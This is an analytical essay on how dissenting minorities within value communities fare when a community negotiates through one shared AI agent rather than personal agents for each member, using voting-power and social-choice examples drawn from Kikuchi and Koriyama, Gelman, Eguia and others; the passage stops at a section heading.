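# How Dissenting Minorities Inside a Value Community Fare Under One Shared AI Agent and Under Personal AI Agents

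## What does it mean for an AI agent to represent a community or one of its members?

A value community is a set of people who share a moral, religious or political outlook and whom outsiders treat as one party in a wider negotiation. Examples include a church that lobbies a government over school funding and an environmental movement that bargains with a farmers' union. These communities usually send a few human spokespeople to bargain. An AI agent, meaning software that can plan and act for someone without instructions at every step, could do much of that work, perhaps cheaply enough for a community to use more than one. A bloc agent negotiates or votes for a whole community, while a personal agent does so for only one person. The choice between them matters most to dissenters, the members who disagree with most of their own community on some matter, because a bloc agent can argue against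 a dissenter while counting them among its supporters.

### Why communities would bargain at all

People with different values can often do better by making a deal than by fighting over the outcome. Suppose Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. If Bob starts to recycle in return for Annie's promise to stop littering, both of them think the world has improved. Philosophers call this moral trade. The example comes from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay in which William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether such trades could shape the very long-term future. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI.)

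Their case for compromise starts from doubt that humanity will ever agree about values. Today people agree largely about goods such as health and wealth, which help with almost any aim. Once technology supplies plenty of those, people will turn to what they value for its own sake, and they may want very different things. A life built for maximum pleasure, for example, could look nothing like one built to satisfy preferences. AI advisers might correct factual mistakes, but people who start from different moral intuitions and reflect in different ways could still end up far apart. Compromise would then be one of the few remaining ways to reach a future that people with many different outlooks would consider very good.

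In the essay's largest-scale example, most of society wants a familiar sort of utopia, and a smaller group wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority takes the Milky Way and the smaller group takes every other reachable galaxy, so each gets nearly everything it wanted. The deal works because one galaxy is plenty for the majority, while the smaller group can always use more. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much less from trade when both sides want ever more of the same resource. They also warn that the scheme could fail if one party extorts another by threatening to do things the other finds abhorrent, or if a majority bans something that it has no use for but a minority prizes. In *Better Futures*, the series that contains the essay, MacAskill (2025) proposes that humanity aim for a state in which many moral points of view can flourish and many futures remain open.

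Unlike the groups in the galaxy example, real communities have members who disagree with each other. When a community's negotiator gives something up, it does so on behalf of the members who objected too. A law or a city budget raises the same problem.

### Why everyone could have a negotiator

Groups bargain through spokespeople partly because the alternatives take too much effort. Two communities that each have one spokesperson need only one conversation. If the communities had 1,900 members in total and every pair of members negotiated, they would need about 1.8 million conversations (n people make n(n − 1)/2 pairs). Economists use the term transaction costs for the effort of finding the other parties, haggling with them and enforcing the result. Ronald Coase, the economist most associated with the idea, argued that people could settle many conflicts privately if transaction costs were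 low.

Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks AI could give everyone a personal advocate. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, he imagines an agent that learns what its user wants and deals with millions of other agents at once, so that work that costs $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, economists expect a similar fall in costs for digital markets. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, envisions agents that represent people faithfully. Early versions exist. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares AI advisers, coaches and delegates in multi-party bargaining, and Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, describe a public platform where each user's agent interviews them and then deliberates in their place.

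An agent can be cheap without serving its user faithfully. Krier concedes that an agent's model of its user will never be perfect, and thinks the hardest part in practice is designing an agent that serves its user and proving that it does. Krier also puts the law and the terms of the company that provides the agent above the user's wishes, so even a personal agent does not answer only to its user.

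### From a member's view to a decision

Suppose a church has 1,000 members who disagree about editing embryos' genes to remove inherited disease. 700 want the law to ban it and 300 want the law to allow it. The church is negotiating with a humanist association of 900 members, all of whom, for simplicity, want to allow it. Each community has one vote per member. Whether the church's 300 dissenters have any influence depends on three layers of choices, which are easy to confuse.

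One question is who the agent represents. "The church" could mean its doctrine, its bishops or its living members, and dissenters' views have a claim to be included only if it means the members. Somebody also has to decide who counts as a member.

Another is the internal rule, which turns the members' views into the position their community takes outside. A winner-take-all rule gives all the community's votes to the majority view, so the church casts 1,000 votes for a ban. A proportional rule divides the votes according to how many members hold each view, so the church casts 700 votes for a ban and 300 against.

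Last comes the rule at the common table, where the communities meet. They might decide by majority vote, divide something in proportion to votes, or require agreement by all. Suppose the church and the association vote on the law by majority, and also divide a medical research fund between embryo editing and other treatments in proportion to votes:

| How the church takes part | Votes against editing | Votes for editing | Law by majority vote | Share of fund for editing |
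|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc agent, winner-take-all rule | 1,000 | 900 | Banned | 47% |
| Bloc agent, proportional rule | 700 | 1,200 | Allowed | 63% |
| Personal agents | 700 | 1,200 | Allowed | 63% |

Changing only the church's internal rule gives the same 1,900 people, with the same opinions, the opposite law. A proportional bloc agent and personal agents also produce identical results, so sharing an agent with their opponents does not by itself explain the dissenters' defeat. But a dissenter's own agent has more freedom to act. It can look for allies and offer or refuse a trade, whereas a bloc agent with a proportional rule may do no more than pass on a head count.

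If a decision requires everyone's agreement and each community sends a bloc agent under a winner-take-all rule, there are two vetoes, and the church's dissenters control neither. If everyone sends a personal agent, there are 1,900 vetoes. A veto's value depends on what happens if the talks fail, a point Forethought makes about bargaining in general. If embryo editing is currently legal, a single dissenter with a personal agent can keep it legal by refusing a ban. If it is currently illegal, any one of the 700 opponents can keep it illegal, and the dissenter can use their veto only to bargain over other issues.

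So many vetoes also encourage people to hold out for an absurd price. Krier discusses this problem for homeowners negotiating with a developer, and proposes that they pool their agents in a bargaining club. Each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and the software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. An owner who overstates their minimum risks killing the deal and gains nothing extra if it goes through. Everyone in the club has a personal agent, but the developer receives a single offer, so giving people personal agents doesn't settle who speaks for them in a shared negotiation.

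### Who the dissenters are

The legal philosopher Leslie Green (1994), in *Internal Minorities and their Rights*, introduced to political theory the idea of the internal minority, a minority inside a group that is itself a minority in the wider society. Much of the later writing concerns members mistreated by their group for who they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010) lists women, children and sexual minorities, along with religious dissenters. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, describes a moral debate stuck between state intervention and a bare right to leave. In a negotiation, the relevant divide is between members' views, which only partly follows the divide between their identities. A woman in the church may well support the ban, and a community that dominates its society has dissenters too.

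Most of the 300 in the church share its faith and most of its politics and simply want the law on embryo editing to go the other way. Even so, they may find it hard to bargain with their own majority. Forethought argues that two people who prize worship, but of different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because they want opposite things from the same part of life. The church's dissenters may find better partners among the humanists. Such an alliance, between people from different communities who agree on some matter against others in their own, is a cross-cutting coalition.

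Other dissenters care far more about the issue than the people around them. If 40 of the 300 carry a gene for a fatal childhood disease, they might give up the church's school subsidies and much else for the right to have a healthy child, but they would still get only 40 votes in a head count. Even someone who agrees with the majority can be this kind of dissenter. A member might think embryo editing is the gravest wrong of the age, while most members only mildly dislike it. If the church's agent therefore trades the ban away for school money, that member has good reason to feel betrayed despite having been on the winning side of the internal vote.

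Bargaining can show how strongly people care, which a simple vote can't, though the method matters. Krier distinguishes negotiations decided by willingness to pay from those where each person has an equal vote, and acknowledges a weakness in the first kind: a poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory just because the farmer needs cash. A price reflects both how much someone cares and how much money they have, so the 40 carriers could desperately want an outcome and still lose an auction for it.

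The hardest dissenter to accommodate rejects being counted as a member at all. Imagine a woman whose parents had her baptised, who has not believed since she was fifteen, and whose name is still on the roll that gives the church its 1,000 votes. Under UNSSC's *Diversity Within Minority Groups*, guidance from the United Nations' staff college, individuals have a right not to identify with a minority group. A fairer internal rule does little for her, since she doesn't want a better share of the church's voice. She wants exit, which means leaving a community's representation, either taking one's share of its weight along or leaving it behind. The difference is large. If 100 people like her leave with their votes and use them to support embryo editing, a winner-take-all church has 900 votes for a ban against 1,000 on the other side, and the technology becomes legal. If they leave their votes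 behind, the church still casts 1,000 and the ban passes, partly on the strength of people who have gone. (The reverse case exists too: a gay member may think of himself as belonging to a church that refuses to count him.)

### How to tell whether dissenters do well

We can judge an arrangement by dissenters' success (how often they get their way) or by their influence (how often their view changes the result). With a winner-take-all bloc agent, the church's 300 dissenters have neither. They lose, and if they all changed their minds, the church would still cast 1,000 votes for a ban. With personal agents they have both. They win by 1,200 votes to 700, and if they switched sides, the ban would win by 1,000 to 900. If the humanist association had 1,100 members instead of 900, the law would allow embryo editing by 1,100 votes to 1,000 even with a winner-take-all church agent. The dissenters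 would then get what they wanted without having affected the result, and they would be unwise to rely on the same luck next time.

Both measures require a series of decisions, and an average over all members can mislead. In a church that splits 700 to 300 on every question, the average member is on the winning side 70% of the time, whether different people lose on each question or the same 300 people lose every time and form a persistent minority.

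The share of resources that serves the dissenters' values is a better measure when the parties are dividing something. In the research fund, that share rises from 47% to 63% because the dissenters' 300 votes out of 1,900, which the winner-take-all rule had given to the other side, now count toward their own values. The percentages can still mislead, because some spending serves both camps. A treatment that cures the disease after birth might satisfy most of the carriers without offending the church's majority. Forethought calls things that two views can both value highly "hybrid goods". Some dissenters also need only a few specific things. The 40 carriers may need one legal exemption and one clinic, and 16% of a research fund would not replace either.

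The last measure is visibility, meaning whether the other parties can see the dissenters' view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a group's leaders may exaggerate the consensus within it to present a united front, and a bloc agent could do the same on their instructions. The humanists would then never learn that 300 church members agree with them. Dissenters don't always want to be seen, since a close community can make life hard for someone it regards as a traitor. An agent could protect them by publishing the number of dissenters but not their names. Dissenters can also do well on the other measures without being visible. If the church's agent quietly wins the carriers their exemption while telling everyone that the church is united, the carriers have what they need, but the next dissenter in the church won't know that anyone dissented before.

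## What happens to a minority's weight when its community votes as one?

In the vote on embryo editing, only the church had dissenters. Most communities have some, so suppose that three communities of 100 people each must choose between policies A and B:

| Community | Want A | Want B | Where a winner-take-all agent puts the 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 40 | A |
| Second | 60 | 40 | A |
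| Third | 10 | 90 | B |
| All three | 130 | 170 | A wins, 200 to 100 |

If each community sends a bloc agent with a winner-take-all rule, A wins by 200 votes to 100. If each person sends a personal agent, B wins by 170 to 130. (Bloc agents with proportional mandates would also produce B.)

Of the 300 people, 90 disagree with their own community: 40 in the first, 40 in the second and 10 in the third. As in the church, the winner-take-all rule counts their votes for the other side, so the 80 who want B count toward A and the 10 who want A count toward B. A therefore gets 200 votes though only 130 people support it.

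The other 210 people agree with their community, and they do better when communities vote as blocs, because A satisfies 120 of them and B only 90. So the majorities in the first two communities have a good reason to like bloc agents, and a majority can usually choose its community's internal rule.

### How few people can win

John Stuart Mill wrote in 1861 that elections by district give power to "a majority of the majority", who may be a minority of the whole. *Which Majority Should Rule?* (Wodak, 2024) illustrates this with 55 voters in five districts of 11. Red wins three districts by 6 votes to 5, Blue wins the other two by 11 to 0, and Red wins the election with 18 of the 55 votes.

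With more and larger communities, the winning side can shrink towards a quarter of the population. Suppose 101 communities have 101 members each. A side can win with 51 people in each of 51 communities, or 2,601 of 10,201 people (25.5%). If the other 50 communities unanimously want the other option, the only internal dissenters are the 50 people in each of the 51 winning communities, and all 2,550 of them lose.

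Political scientists call a result like this an election inversion. *Election Inversions by the U.S. Electoral College* (2010) defines it as an election in which the candidate or party with the most votes nationwide loses because an opponent wins more electoral votes or seats. It can happen in any system with two tiers. George W. Bush in 2000 and Donald Trump in 2016 became president this way. Wodak notes that in Australia, five of 45 federal referendums won a nationwide majority but failed because they did not win in most states.

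Real inversions are usually much closer than the 25% example. Australia's Labor party lost the 1998 election with 50.98% of the vote. But people often choose a church or a movement for its values, which isn't how they choose an electoral district. On a given question, some value communities may be almost unanimous while others split down the middle. Inversions arise from that kind of unevenness, so they could plausibly be more common, and more lopsided, between value communities than between districts.

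Wodak argues that if a majority should rule at all, it should be the majority of people. Part of the argument rests on anonymity, the condition that a result shouldn't depend on which particular people hold which view. Wodak starts from a version of the 55-voter election that Blue wins, then has one Blue voter and one Red voter trade districts. Red now wins, although nobody has changed their mind. A dissenter's success can therefore depend on which communities their allies belong to. Wodak doesn't defend majority rule itself, though, and some theorists, such as Arash Abizadeh, defend federalism and a view of democracy that doesn't rest on majorities.

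### Why counting people singly favours dissenters

The result in the three-community example holds much more generally. Suppose there is one yes-or-no question and each community's weight equals its number of members. Call the option that wins under bloc voting X and the other option Y. Then let

- W be the total weight of all communities, and Wₓ the weight of those that back X;
- S₁ be the number of dissenters inside the communities that back X (these people want Y);
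- S₂ be the number of dissenters inside the communities that back Y (these people want X).

The number of people who want X is Wₓ − S₁ + S₂. If Y wins when everyone votes singly, then fewer than half of all people want X:

Wₓ − S₁ + S₂ < W/2

Rearranging gives

S₁ − S₂ > Wₓ − W/2

X won the bloc vote, so Wₓ is more than half of W. The right-hand side is therefore positive, and S₁ is larger than S₂. Since Y satisfies the S₁ dissenters and X satisfies the S₂ dissenters, individual counting satisfies more internal dissenters whenever the two methods disagree. In the example, S₁ − S₂ is 80 − 10 = 70, and Wₓ − W/2 is 200 − 150 = 50. The inequality also means that if the blocs back X by a wide margin while most people want Y, very many people must disagree with their own bloc's vote.

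A view that 20% of people hold in every community loses under both methods. It wins no communities when each votes as a bloc, and it loses 80 to 20 when people vote individually. Personal agents would count this minority accurately, but it would still lose unless its members could trade with dissenters in other communities or the parties were dividing a resource in proportion to votes.

Some dissenters would also lose out if everyone voted individually. The 10 people in the third community who want A get it under bloc voting because majorities in other communities want it too, but they would not get it under individual voting.

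The proof also holds only if each community's weight is proportional to its size. Suppose communities of 100, 10 and 10 people each cast one vote. Both small communities unanimously want X, and the large one splits 65 to 35 in favour of Y. X wins the bloc vote by two to one, although Y would win by 65 to 55 if people voted individually. The 35 dissenters in the large community get what they want only under bloc voting. Giving small communities extra weight can therefore help dissenters in large ones if the small communities agree with them.

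### Why communities choose winner-take-all

*The winner-take-all dilemma* (Kikuchi and Koriyama, 2023) shows why each community has a reason to keep the winner-take-all rule, even though it can leave most people on the losing side.

In their model, several communities choose between two options. A community's vote margin is the share of its members who want the first option minus the share who want the second. A 60–40 split gives a margin of 0.2, and a 10–90 split gives −0.8. Each community's internal rule uses this margin to divide the community's weight between the options, and the option with more total weight wins.

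Each community picks its rule before it knows its members' views on future questions. It wants the best expected result for its average member, who gains 1 point from a result they like and loses 1 point from a result they don't. A community that splits 60–40 therefore averages 0.2 points per member if the majority's option wins and −0.2 if it loses.

Suppose a community does turn out to favour the first option by 60 to 40. Moving more of its weight to that option can only raise the option's chances, whatever the other communities do. The same is true at 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. The community therefore does best to put all its weight behind its majority every time, and it can decide on this in advance without guessing what anyone else will choose. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy. (Strictly, winner-take-all is weakly dominant: it never does worse than another rule and sometimes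 does better.)

When every community reasons like this, the size of the margins stops mattering. A community that splits 51–49 has as much influence as one that splits 99–1, although its average member has far less at stake. In the three-community example, the winner-take-all rule gives the communities 0.2, 0.2 and −0.8 points. Under the proportional rule, B wins and the scores are −0.2, −0.2 and 0.8. If each community is equally likely to be the one that feels strongly, its expected score is about −0.13 under winner-take-all and +0.13 under the proportional rule. All three would accept a small loss on two questions out of three to avoid a big loss on the third. No community can secure this trade alone, because one that splits its weight while the others don't only loses influence. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone's best individual choice leaves everyone worse off than they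 could have been.

Kikuchi and Koriyama prove this under two assumptions. First, no community may hold more than half of the total weight, since it would then dictate the result. Second, every combination of vote margins must be possible, however unlikely. The second assumption allows for communities whose opinions move together and communities that nearly always lean one way. It is harder to defend for a church that seems certain never to vote against its own creed, but even a tiny chance that the church might do so is enough.

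The theorem promises that some other set of rules would be better for every community. That set isn't always the plain proportional rule. Kikuchi and Koriyama consider three states with their real electoral votes, 29 each for Florida and New York and 3 for Wyoming, and assume that all vote margins are equally likely. Their scores translate into the following chances that a random resident gets the result they want:

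| State | Winner-take-all | Proportional | One person, one vote | A compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 62.5% | 66.6% | 67.2% | 63.6% |
| New York | 62.5% | 66.6% | 66.2% | 63.6% |
| Wyoming | 62.5% | 51.7% | 50.4% | 63.6% |

Under winner-take-all, any two of the three states form a majority, so Wyoming has as much influence as Florida. Wyoming would be foolish to give this up for the proportional rule. Under the compromise, a state's influence depends on its margin in the same way for all three states, regardless of their electoral votes. Everyone gains, but only by about one percentage point. Defenders of the Electoral College often argue that it protects small states, and here winner-take-all does protect the small community, but it disadvantages residents of the larger ones.

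With many communities, the case for the proportional rule is stronger. If opinions in different communities are independent and favour neither option on average, then with enough communities the proportional rule is better for every one of them than any other rule they might all share. In the working-paper version, *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma* (2022), Kikuchi and Koriyama simulated ten billion elections under the Electoral College and found that 51 communities were enough. Residents of the smallest states had a score about 15% lower under winner-take-all than under the proportional rule. The difference in outcomes is small, because a voter in a state with 3 electoral votes has almost no influence under either rule. Moving from winner-take-all to the proportional rule raises their chance of getting the president they want from 50.6% to 50.7%, and a Californian's from 61.8% to 63.1%.

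The simulation also included a partial reform, loosely based on the system in Maine and Nebraska, in which each state casts two electoral votes by winner-take-all and divides the rest proportionally. Every state did better than under winner-take-all, and small states did better than under the fully proportional rule, because two votes are a large part of their total.

Actual states behave much as the model predicts. Nearly all have used winner-take-all since the 1830s. In 2004, only 34.1% of Colorado's voters approved a proposal to divide the state's electoral votes proportionally. Kikuchi and Koriyama cite an analysis by Claus Beisbart and Luc Bovens, which found that the switch would have left Coloradans worse off. To escape the dilemma, communities would have to change together, for example by agreeing that every agent at the common table must divide its votes.

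Dissenters' interests differ from those of the average member, whose score the communities maximise. On any particular question, members outvoted in their community would prefer it to divide its weight, because their side would then get some of it. Someone who expects to be in the majority on most questions may still accept winner-take-all in advance in exchange for more influence overall, but a persistent minority has no such reason to accept it.

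Kikuchi and Koriyama show that their result still holds when communities take into account how strongly people feel. The church could give the 40 carriers of a fatal disease as much extra weight as it liked when deciding which side to support, and it would still do best to cast all its votes for that side. They also prove that, unless one party decides everything, no voting method can both make efficient use of people's reports of how much they care and give everyone a reason to report honestly. Someone who mildly prefers A does better by claiming to care enormously. Personal agents would have the same incentive to exaggerate in a vote without trades or payments, but the damage would be smaller, because if everyone exaggerates as much as possible, all the reports are equally strong and the result is an ordinary majority vote.

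These calculations assume that everyone votes. *Jumping on the bandwagon and off the Titanic* (2024), an experimental study of turnout, instead models three groups whose members can stay home to avoid the burden of voting. Each person weighs that burden against the chance of changing the result, so someone whose side always loses inside their group has little reason to turn out. Kikuchi and Koriyama cite Melis Kartal's finding that winner-take-all discourages turnout when voting is more burdensome for some people than for others. A community's recorded split may therefore understate how many dissenters it has. An agent that votes without burdening its user could remove this distortion, whether it belongs to one person or polls a whole community.

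### Can an outvoted member still gain?

A bloc sometimes casts some members' votes for a side they oppose. Those members may still benefit overall, because on other occasions the bloc adds the votes of people who disagree with them to their side.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, works this out for nine people who decide by majority. Each is equally likely to want either option, independently of the others. Gelman measures voting power as the chance that one person's vote changes the result:

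| Arrangement | Power inside a bloc | Power outside | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocs | – | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| One bloc of three | 0.391 | 0.156 | 0.234 |
| One bloc of five | 0.375 | 0 | 0.208 |
| Three blocs of three | 0.250 | – | 0.250 |

A member of the single bloc of three decides the overall result if their two partners disagree with each other and the other six people split 3–3 or 4–2. The partners' disagreement, which has a probability of 1/2, lets the member decide how the bloc votes. The split among the other six, which has a probability of 50/64, lets the bloc's three votes settle the result. The member's chance of deciding the result is the product of these probabilities, 0.391, well above the 0.273 that everyone has without blocs.

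The voting power of the six people outside the bloc falls to 0.156, so they have good reason to form blocs of their own. Once they do, everyone has 0.250, less than they started with. Gelman found that individuals face the same dilemma as communities two decades before Kikuchi and Koriyama proved it more generally.

In Gelman's model, the most useful bloc has about 1.4 times as many members as the square root of the number of voters. For the 1,900 people in the church and the humanist association, that would be around 60. But the model treats people's opinions as independent coin tosses. Gelman considers this assumption a reasonable starting point for a legislature but a poor description of a large electorate, where opinions are correlated. Opinions in a value community are correlated too, so the assumption also describes it poorly.

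*Voting Blocs, Coalitions and Parties* (Eguia, 2006) gives a smaller example in which five people decide by majority, again with independent and evenly balanced opinions. Without blocs, each person has an 11/16 chance of getting the result they want. If three of them form a bloc, its members' chance rises to 12/16 and the two outsiders' chance falls to 8/16.

Suppose Ana, one of the three members, wants "yes". The other four people can vote in 16 ways. In two of these, exactly one of her partners wants "yes" and both outsiders want "no". Ana would lose without the bloc, but with it she and her ally outvote their partner, and all three votes go to "yes", which wins. In one case, both her partners want "no" and both outsiders want "yes", so she would win without the bloc but loses with it. In the other 13 cases, the bloc makes no difference to her.

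In the one bad case, Ana could get her way by breaking her promise and voting with the outsiders. Feix, Lepelley and colleagues (2007) point out in *On the Voting Power of an Alliance and the Subsequent Power* that an alliance works only if its members resist this temptation. A bloc agent would remove the temptation, because Ana could no longer cast her own vote.

### When the same people keep losing

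Ana's gain depends on her partners disagreeing with each other. Suppose they always agree, while Ana's opinions remain independent of theirs. On her own, she wins whenever they want what she wants, which is half the time. When they oppose her, she can still win if both outsiders agree with her, which happens in a quarter of those cases. Her overall chance of winning is 10/16. Inside the bloc, she wins only when her partners agree with her, so her chance falls to 8/16, the same as an outsider's. Her partners' chance rises from 14/16 to 16/16.

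The break-even point lies between these extremes. Let q be the chance that Ana's two partners agree with each other. In the bloc, she loses only if they agree with each other and oppose her, so her chance of winning is 1 − q/2. On her own, her chance is 5/8 when they agree with each other and 3/4 when they don't, which averages to 3/4 − q/8. The two chances are equal when q is 2/3, so Ana is better off alone if her partners agree with each other more often than that. If they always oppose her, her chance of winning is 1/4 alone and zero in the bloc.

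Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Annexations and Alliances*, prove that when people's opinions are independent, a bloc member's power over the final outcome equals their power inside the bloc multiplied by the bloc's power in the full vote. In their example, six people need four votes to pass anything, and each has a power of 5/16. If three of them form a bloc that decides by majority, each member has a power of 1/2 inside the bloc and the bloc has a power of 7/8 in the full vote, so each member's power rises to 7/16. The power of each person outside the bloc falls to 1/8.

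A persistent dissenter like Ana has no power inside the bloc, because her partners never need her vote. The theorem doesn't strictly apply once her partners vote alike, but the same reasoning does. If she can't change how the bloc votes, the bloc's power has no effect on her influence. Giving the community a stronger negotiator may only make members like her lose more reliably.

Felsenthal and Machover distinguish an alliance, whose members agree on an internal rule, from an annexation, in which one voter takes over other people's votes. If a church's bloc agent took instructions only from its bishops, it would be closer to an annexation. Ordinary members would then have no power through the bloc even if they agreed with each other.

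The internal rule can also determine whether an alliance is worth joining. If the bloc of three backs a proposal only when all three want it, each member's power drops to 7/32, which is less than each had alone. Felsenthal and Machover imagine an alliance of Germany, the Netherlands and Luxembourg in the European Union's Council of Ministers, which had 15 members at the time. No internal voting rule would leave all three better off, even though the bloc would have slightly more power than the sum of their separate powers. Feix and colleagues suggest choosing at random, with carefully chosen odds, whose opinion the bloc follows when members disagree. Two members of unequal power can never both gain by voting as a bloc, but a lottery lets them form one without either losing power.

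Another of Eguia's examples shows the same contrast in a chamber of 100 legislators, where a bill needs 51 votes. Fifty liberals support every bill, and 20 conservatives oppose every bill. The other 30 legislators are moderates, who each support a third of the bills, with ten of them supporting any given bill. Without blocs, every bill passes 60 to 40, and a moderate gets their way only a third of the time.

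Now all 30 moderates form a bloc with ten of the conservatives. The bloc's members oppose each bill by 30 to 10, so all 40 vote against it, and the bill fails with 50 votes. A moderate gets their way two-thirds of the time. Each moderate loses some votes within the bloc but is much better off for having joined.

This works because different moderates support different bills. Suppose instead that the same ten support every bill and the other 20 oppose every bill. The vote totals in the chamber and in the bloc stay the same, and the average moderate's success rate still doubles from a third to two-thirds. But the ten go from winning every time to losing every time. Anyone who looked only at the totals would conclude that the bloc helped moderates in both cases.

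### Which members leave a bloc

A bloc whose members can leave lasts only if they gain by staying. Eguia finds that whether it holds together depends on the member least likely to share its usual position, who in a right-leaning party is the most left-leaning member. If that member gains by belonging, everyone else does too. Members at the other extreme have no better option, because a proposal that their own side rejects is unlikely to pass with their opponents' votes.

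In the 100-seat chamber, the moderates are the members who might leave the bloc. A moderate who leaves and supports a bill raises its total from 50 votes to 51, so it passes. All 30 moderates are tempted to do this, although they would all be worse off if the bloc dissolved. Looser discipline can remove this temptation. Suppose the bloc votes together only when three-quarters of its members agree, and otherwise lets everyone vote freely. If all 40 members stay, the split of 30 to 10 just reaches the threshold and every bill still fails. If one moderate leaves and opposes the next bill, only 29 opponents remain in the bloc, too few to bind the others. The ten supporters then vote freely and the bill passes by 60 to 40 against the departed moderate's wishes, which gives moderates a reason to stay.

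This doesn't keep a persistent dissenter in the bloc. If the same ten moderates support every bill, one of them can leave without reducing the number of opponents in the bloc. The rest of the bloc still votes against the bill, but the defector's vote brings it to 51, and it passes. The three-quarters rule would let these dissenters vote freely without leaving only if there were at least 11 of them, enough to keep the majority below the threshold. Looser discipline therefore protects a persistent minority only if it is large enough.

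Eguia also finds that predictable groups have trouble forming stable blocs. In an assembly of 101 with two equally large parties and independents in between, each party can form a stable bloc of up to 31 members if each member has a 55% chance of taking the party's usual side. If the chance is 90%, the largest stable bloc has three members. When a party's position is almost certain in advance, a member who leaves can still count on the others to vote the party's usual way, and is free to vote differently when they occasionally disagree. Value communities are predictable on the questions they care about most, so voting advantages alone may not be enough to keep one together. People also stay in a church for its services, friendships and schools, which are not in the model. Eguia suggests two remedies. A bloc can loosen its discipline, or its members can agree to dissolve it if anyone leaves,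 so that nobody can benefit from it without belonging.

How well a dissenter does outside a bloc depends on which blocs the others form. In the five-person case, outsiders had no influence because the bloc of three controlled every decision. Eguia also considers seven people, three of whom support a quarter of proposals and four of whom support three-quarters. If the first three form one bloc and three of the other four form another, the remaining person gets the result they want 85% of the time, compared with 69% when there are no blocs. The two blocs' votes often cancel out, so the remaining person decides. Joining the like-minded bloc would lower their success rate to 78%.

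Eguia applied the theory to 419 non-unanimous US Supreme Court decisions from 1995 to 2004, calculating how hypothetical voting blocs would have changed them. In the stable arrangements, three of the four liberal justices formed one bloc, the three most conservative justices formed another, and the remaining three stayed independent. Eguia assumes that joining a bloc would not have changed the justices' opinions on any case. The calculation measures their incentives to form blocs and isn't evidence that they ever agreed to do so.

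In all of Eguia's examples, members who leave the bloc keep their votes. The threat to leave would be much weaker if they lost them. If a moderate in the 100-seat chamber had to give up their vote to leave, the bill would still have only 50 votes, one short of what it needs, so the bloc could let them go.

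## Can a single agent be designed to carry its minority's views?

A bloc agent doesn't have to follow its majority. Its designers could tell it to weigh everyone's views, for example by averaging them. But "averaging" can mean several rules, and some of them leave dissenters with nothing.

Suppose a community of 100 people has 100 units of resources to spend. The 70 mainstream members value only a temple, and the 30 dissenters value only an observatory. The table shows how many units go to the temple and how many to the observatory:

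| Rule | Everyone gains equally from a unit | Dissenters gain three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the sum of utilities | 100–0 | 0–100 |
| Maximise the product of utilities | 70–30 | 70–30 |
| Average everyone's preferred split | 70–30 | 70–30 |
| Give each personal agent one unit | 70–30 | 70–30 |

The sum rule maximizes total utility, meaning the sum of what each person gains. A unit spent on the temple adds 70 to the total and a unit spent on the observatory adds 30, so the temple gets all 100 units. If each dissenter gains three times as much as each of the others, a unit spent on the observatory adds 90, and the observatory gets everything instead. The switch happens when dissenters gain 2.33 times as much, so near that point a small error in measuring their gains could move all 100 units.

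The product rule comes from the mathematician John Nash's solution to bargaining problems. If the temple gets x units, the product of all 100 people's utilities is x⁷⁰ × (100 − x)³⁰. The product is largest when 70/x = 30/(100 − x), which gives x = 70. Tripling the dissenters' utilities multiplies the product by 3³⁰ for every split, so the best split stays the same.

The result depends on whom the designer counts as a party. If the agent treats the two camps as two bargainers and maximises x × (100 − x), each camp gets 50 units. This would benefit dissenters greatly, but it would also benefit any three people who declared themselves a camp.

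### What a single agent can add to a fair split

So far the product rule has done no more than personal agents would, but it does better when there is something both sides like. Suppose the community could also build a school, and everyone values a unit spent on it at 80% of a unit spent on their favourite project. The product rule puts all 100 units into the school. Everyone then gets the equivalent of 80 units, whereas the 70–30 split gave the mainstream 70 and the dissenters 30. Personal agents could reach the same deal, but only by negotiating. If each spent its own unit on its user's favourite, the school would get nothing, and the same would happen under a shared agent that averaged everyone's preferred split.

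*Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) recommends the product rule for people who pool their money. It proves that the rule spends each person's contribution only on projects the person values at least a little, and that no other division would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. If everyone contributes equally and 30% of people value only certain projects, those projects get at least 30% of the money.

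The rule relies on people to report their own values, and they can gain by misreporting them. If the mainstream members claim to value the school at 60% instead of 80%, the rule moves 25 units from the school to the temple. The mainstream's true gain rises from 80 to 85, and the dissenters' falls from 80 to 60. Brandl and colleagues note that, as with voting methods, no efficient rule except dictatorship avoids this problem.

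### Averages that nobody wants

Averaging worked for the budget because each side could use part of the money. But if 70 members want no dam in their valley and 30 want one that is 100 metres high, the average is a 30-metre dam that nobody asked for. It might flood the valley and still supply too little water. The median is no dam, which is the majority's view. Averaging also gives members a reason to exaggerate, since one who wants a 40-metre dam can raise the average by asking for 100.

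An agent that negotiates for a community also needs to know which aims matter most, so the community might give it a ranking of them. Lederer (2025) notes in *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* that if 51% of the weight is behind one ranking and 49% is behind its exact reverse, most classic methods for combining them return the first ranking unchanged. His alternative guarantees that a ranking with 30% of the weight agrees with the final ranking on at least 30% of all pairs of items, rounded down.

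This promise is weaker than it may appear. Suppose the mainstream ranks five aims A, B, C, D, E and the dissenters rank them in the reverse order. There are ten pairs of aims, so the dissenters are entitled to have three ordered their way. The ranking A, B, E, D, C gives them exactly three but puts their favourite aim, E, third, so they get nothing if the agent's negotiating power runs out after two aims.

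A community could instead send several agents with different rankings. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, prove that any larger number of rankings can be reduced to ten so that if 30% of members put the same set of aims at the top, at least three of the ten rankings do too. However, no method can always preserve, for every pair of aims, the share of members who prefer one to the other.

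### Ten delegates or five statements

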